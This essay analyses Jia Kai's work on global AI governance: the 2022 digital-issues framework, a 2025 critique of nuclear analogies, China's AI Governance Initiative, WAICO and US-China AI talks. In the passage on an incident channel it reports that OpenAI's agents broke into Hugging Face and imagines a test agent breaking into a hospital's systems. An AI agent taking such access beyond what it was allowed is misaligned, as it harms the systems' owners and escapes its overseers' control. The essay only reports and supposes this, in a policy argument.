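In the abstract of their 2022 paper, Jia and Chen promise to "explain the heterogeneity" among digital issues. In the conclusion, they claim only that the model can "describe and compare" issues, and they leave open why some attempts at cooperation succeed and others fail.

Their own table supports the modest version, since it shows that the nature of an issue and the distribution of power don't determine how countries govern it. The early internet and AI are both comedies of the commons with decentralized power, yet the internet comes under technocracy and AI under democracy. The later internet and digital tax are both tragedies of the commons with decentralized power, and they differ in the same way. The internet also stayed under technocracy when its commons supposedly changed from comedy to tragedy. The only remaining pattern is that both issues with centralized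 power come under democracy, and two cases are too few to establish a rule.

The mechanism cannot explain the rules, because it describes how people make them. The model would yield a prediction only if someone fixed the answers on issue and power before negotiations began and stated what outcome they imply. Nobody could have predicted the collapse of Pillar One from the labels "tragedy, decentralized, democracy", since Jia and Chen gave the same labels to a deal they expected to succeed. The algorithm paper comes closer to a testable claim with its ranking of easy and hard subjects.

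Jia and Chen also ask whether specialist bodies such as the OECD or political ones such as the UN will lead. On tax, this is still unsettled. Countries in the OECD's tax talks have asked it for a plan to continue work on the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. Governments are also negotiating a UN tax convention, and some want it to require countries to renegotiate existing treaties, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*.

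Cai Cuihong and Li Yuhua of Fudan University cite the paper in *全球数字治理赤字* but explain the failures of global digital governance with their own scheme rather than its model. They blame great-power rivalry, the backlash against globalisation, the unequal distribution of digital power and how fast the technology changes.

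## What part China should play in making AI rules

The 2022 framework does not address what any one country should do about digital issues. Jia has since come closer to that question, but he has said little publicly about China's role in particular. His most recent statement is his June 2026 lecture in Shenzhen. His most detailed is a 2025 article with his Shanghai Jiao Tong colleague Su Ruolin, which argues against treating AI like nuclear technology.

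### The Shenzhen lecture

In a section headed "Open Source or Monopoly?", Shenzhen Daily's report gives DeepSeek as its example of open source. The Chinese company's cheap open-weight model surprised the industry in January 2025. For monopoly, the report cites the estimated US$7 trillion invested in AI infrastructure and the chipmaker Nvidia's value of more than US$5 trillion. It then contrasts light American regulation with China's proposal to develop AI as an international public good that all countries can benefit from. The section ends with the idea that whoever shapes the principles for governing AI may gain the most influence over the next wave of industrial change.

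The report doesn't attribute this passage to Jia by name, but a remark it does attribute to him is consistent with it. Jia argued that the Hollywood writers' strike was really about who owns the copyright in AI-generated work and whether writers have a right to know when AI is involved, rather than about banning AI. He evidently thinks early rules can shape an industry, but that doesn't mean he wants China to seek the influence that comes from writing them.

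Both contrasts in the passage pair things that aren't directly comparable. Open models don't break up the chip market, since many of them, including DeepSeek's, were trained on Nvidia hardware. Light regulation concerns how a government treats its own companies, while a public good is something it offers other countries, so a government can be strict at home and generous abroad. China's rules on generative AI are stricter than America's.

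### Su and Jia against the nuclear analogy

Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the nuclear analogy trap"), respond to several well-known proposals to model AI governance on nuclear controls. Yoshua Bengio argued for limiting the spread of frontier AI much as governments limit nuclear technology. Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison drew lessons from Cold War arms control. António Guterres called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Su and Jia write that Guterres took the idea from Kissinger and Allison, but he made his speech in July 2023, three months before the Kissinger and Allison article that Su and Jia cite.

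Su and Jia's main objection is that AI and nuclear weapons spread differently. Nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large facilities that inspectors can watch, whereas AI needs algorithms, data and computing power, and much of its progress has come from openly shared work. They put AI closer to solar power, using a comparison from the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who thought nuclear power required a central authority while solar power suited loose, self-organised management.

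Su and Jia also distinguish two kinds of ignorance. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but may not know where it is, which they call "information asymmetry". They describe AI as a case of "common ignorance", because neither the regulator nor the developer can predict which harms will appear or where. Inspectors with a fixed list of things to look for would therefore miss many harms.

The other half of the article is about the United States and China. Su and Jia argue that the two economies depend on each other in a way the American and Soviet economies never did, that many other countries now matter, and that one side's gain need not be the other's loss. They warn that treating the relationship as a new Cold War could produce the feared arms race, and they accuse American hawks of promoting the comparison to win support for a tougher China policy.

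Su and Jia's main example is the export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, which restricted advanced chips and model weights and which the Trump administration dropped that May. They say DeepSeek's openness proves such a blockade ineffective. But DeepSeek's release showed only how easily a model can leave China, which is little evidence of whether chips can get in, and Su and Jia concede that it may not mean China has broken through the American restrictions. Elsewhere in the article they recommend controlling the components through which AI spreads instead of its final uses. The obvious components are chips and model weights, which are the ones the American rule covered.

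### The Global AI Governance Initiative

China's official position rests on the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a statement of eleven short clauses without legal force. Several of them bear on who should make the rules:

- **Sovereignty:** anyone who supplies AI to another country should obey its laws and accept its jurisdiction. China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion abroad or to interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social systems.
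- **Exclusive blocs:** China opposes groupings along ideological lines that obstruct other countries' AI development, as well as "unilateral coercive measures" that cut supply chains. The clause names no country, but it plainly describes American export controls.
- **Open source:** countries should share knowledge about AI and make the technology open source.
- **Developing countries:** they should have more representation and a stronger voice, with equal rights, opportunities and rules, and should receive aid to close the gap in technology and in the capacity to govern it.
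- **A UN body:** China supports discussing, within the UN framework, an international institution to coordinate AI development, safety and governance.

The sovereignty clause would help a small country deal with a powerful foreign platform. It would also help a government that wants to keep foreign criticism away from its citizens, since it doesn't distinguish manipulation from unwelcome opinion. The clause on a UN body commits China only to supporting a discussion, and leaves open what powers the body would have.

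Su and Jia agree with much of this. They oppose blocs and technology blockades, defend open source and favour "agile governance", meaning rules that regulators revise quickly as the technology changes. These positions are common among Chinese scholars. Xue Lan and Zhao Jing (2024), for example, also recommend agile governance, along with bodies to connect the various parties. The overlap is therefore poor evidence that Jia speaks for the government or that the government took its ideas from him. The 2023 text doesn't contain the phrase "international public good", which China took up later.

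### WAICO

China proposed WAICO at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO has its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The signatories include Laos and, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, none of which belongs to the G7.

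Membership has since grown. Mchunu (2026) reports in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* that China's legislature ratified the agreement in November and that the foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was taking the lead in ratifying and would now work to get the organisation running. The organisation's early work is to focus on practical cooperation and on building skills and institutions in developing countries. Xi Jinping has separately pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. Spread evenly over the five years and across the 118 countries that the UN found missing from the main governance processes, they would amount to eight or nine places per country each year.

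### UN-wide rules or a deal between the leading powers

Supporters of UN-wide rules argue that AI affects countries that had no say in its design, and that two governments whose companies lead the market may write rules that keep them in front. China has repeatedly called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. Su and Jia also worry that the prospect of a deal among great powers could speed up AI development. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted countries that came late to the technology, so a government that expects a similar AI treaty has a reason to develop AI as fast as it can beforehand.

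The case for a smaller group is that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so the two governments could deal with most of the danger at the frontier without waiting for 191 others. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is more specific than anything agreed at the UN's first Global Dialogue. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) suggest that the great powers may form a "privileged group", one that gains enough from a public good to supply it whether or not others contribute. They warn that the same powers may also race each other if they make decisions separately. Jia is one of the paper's sixteen authors, but it carries a notice that authorship does not imply agreement with every point, so it is weak evidence of his own opinion.

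The talks planned for September 2026 took place, with modest results. During Xi's state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports. As announced, the agreement sets no limits on what either country may build. The governments also used different terms in public. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due in November.

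An incident channel could still be valuable. Suppose an AI agent under test at an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. Chinese officials would want to know within hours whether it was an accident or an attack, and they could find out that quickly by calling Washington but not through a UN meeting.

The most concrete result of the 2026 summit, a hotline, follows the US–Soviet model that Su and Jia reject. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. But Su and Jia object mainly to denying other countries the technology, which a hotline doesn't do. Their claim that the great powers lack any agreed "bottom line" on AI risk is weaker, because the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was one, and they don't discuss it.

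Jia's published views favour broad participation. In 2022 he and Chen classed power over AI as decentralized, and he and Su want companies, researchers and civil society, as well as governments, involved in making policy. For dangers at the frontier, the case for the smaller group is still stronger, as long as capability stays concentrated. If models that anyone can download match the best closed ones after a few months, a deal between Washington and Beijing would limit those dangers only for those months.

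### Open-weight models as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can stop others from using it. The weights of an open model meet both conditions, because copying them costs almost nothing and the company that published them can't take them back.

But running the model requires a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Chips are scarce, and governments can withhold them. Blomquist and colleagues made a similar point, fearing that the American restrictions of January 2025 could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots".

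Open weights still help poorer countries a lot. A hospital or ministry can adapt a model to a local language and keep its data at home, and no foreign company can cut off its access. In July 2026 Xi called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" and warned that unequal access to digital infrastructure could create "new historical injustices", according to Communicate's *Two AI futures emerge as China champions open models*. Jiang Tianjiao (2026), of Fudan University, argues that AI should be a public resource and not a tool of monopoly for a few countries, but acknowledges the risks to data and network security. Su and Jia argue that people discover what AI is good for by trying it in many settings, so restricting it to approved users would slow innovation and widen the gap between countries.

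Sceptics answer that companies publish weights for commercial reasons, such as attracting developers and undercutting rivals that charge for access. Alex He, in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, considers China's commitment real but dependent on conditions that may not last. He takes WAICO's launch and the release of Kimi K3, the most powerful Chinese open-weight model up to then, as signs that it will hold for now. Models released out of self-interest can still be a public good, but their supply is uncertain. If Chinese companies decided to charge for their next models, other countries would still have the old ones, but these would soon be out of date.

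The misuse objection is harder to answer. Someone who has the weights can train the safeguards out of a model, and the developer can't monitor its use or suspend an account. That is why Bengio wanted limits on openness. Su and Jia reply that the nuclear comparison exaggerates the danger, that AI is closer to infrastructure than to a weapon, and that societies must learn to live with uncertainty. But their own idea of common ignorance weakens this reply, because if nobody can predict what harm a model may do, that is a reason for caution about a release that nobody can reverse.

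China's Initiative has the same problem. It encourages open-source AI but also wants AI to be traceable and always under human control, and a developer cannot trace what strangers do with downloaded weights. Its clause on testing systems and grading them by risk offers a possible solution. Developers could freely publish the weights of models that test below a certain level of danger and hold back the rest. This would be hard because the tests would have to anticipate what people can add to a model after release. Sharing the tests is also awkward because work on safety can advance capabilities, as Blomquist and colleagues point out. Su and Jia do not suggest a level at which openness should stop, so their defence of it is persuasive for ordinary models but not for the most dangerous ones.

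### WAICO and the United Nations

WAICO's defenders can point out that its founding agreement commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter and that Guterres attended the signing. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026) presents the organisation as a response to calls from the Global South, a loose term for developing countries. This defence has some merit, since the UN's new panel and Dialogue neither train officials nor pay for computing power. Rich countries have also long had their own clubs in the OECD and the G7, so it would be odd to blame fragmentation only on WAICO, whose members are mostly poorer countries.

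However, the Initiative referred to an institution within the UN framework, and WAICO is independent of the UN. China proposed it, hosts it and was the first to ratify its agreement. China Economic Review, drawing on the Chinese magazine Caixin, calls it part of a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Even with 38 members, it has about a fifth as many as the UN, and far more countries attended the Dialogue in Geneva. Governments with few AI specialists will also have to choose which meetings to send them to.

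Chinese scholars also worry about fragmentation. In *China's vision for global AI governance*, Xiao concludes from the July 2026 Geneva meetings that AI is speeding up while its governance is fragmenting. Others treat some division as unavoidable. Xue Lan told the China Development Forum in March 2024 that AI falls under a regime complex and that no country, international organisation or company can settle its governance alone.

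Su and Jia also describe AI governance as a regime complex, and they see little reason to expect the differences between the American, European, British and Chinese systems to shrink. In the 2021 guideline study, Jia and Zhang had called for universal supervision. A single authority is much harder to reconcile with the later article, but Jia wrote the two papers with different co-authors, so it isn't certain that he changed his mind.

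That article appeared shortly before China proposed WAICO, so it does not assess the organisation. Its reasoning gives no grounds for opposing a new institution in itself. WAICO training courses would add to the UN's work without contradicting any rule. Fragmentation would become a risk later if WAICO wrote safety tests or technical standards that conflicted with those of ISO and IEC. Su and Jia would also object if only governments had a say in WAICO's decisions, because they want companies, researchers and civil society to take part.
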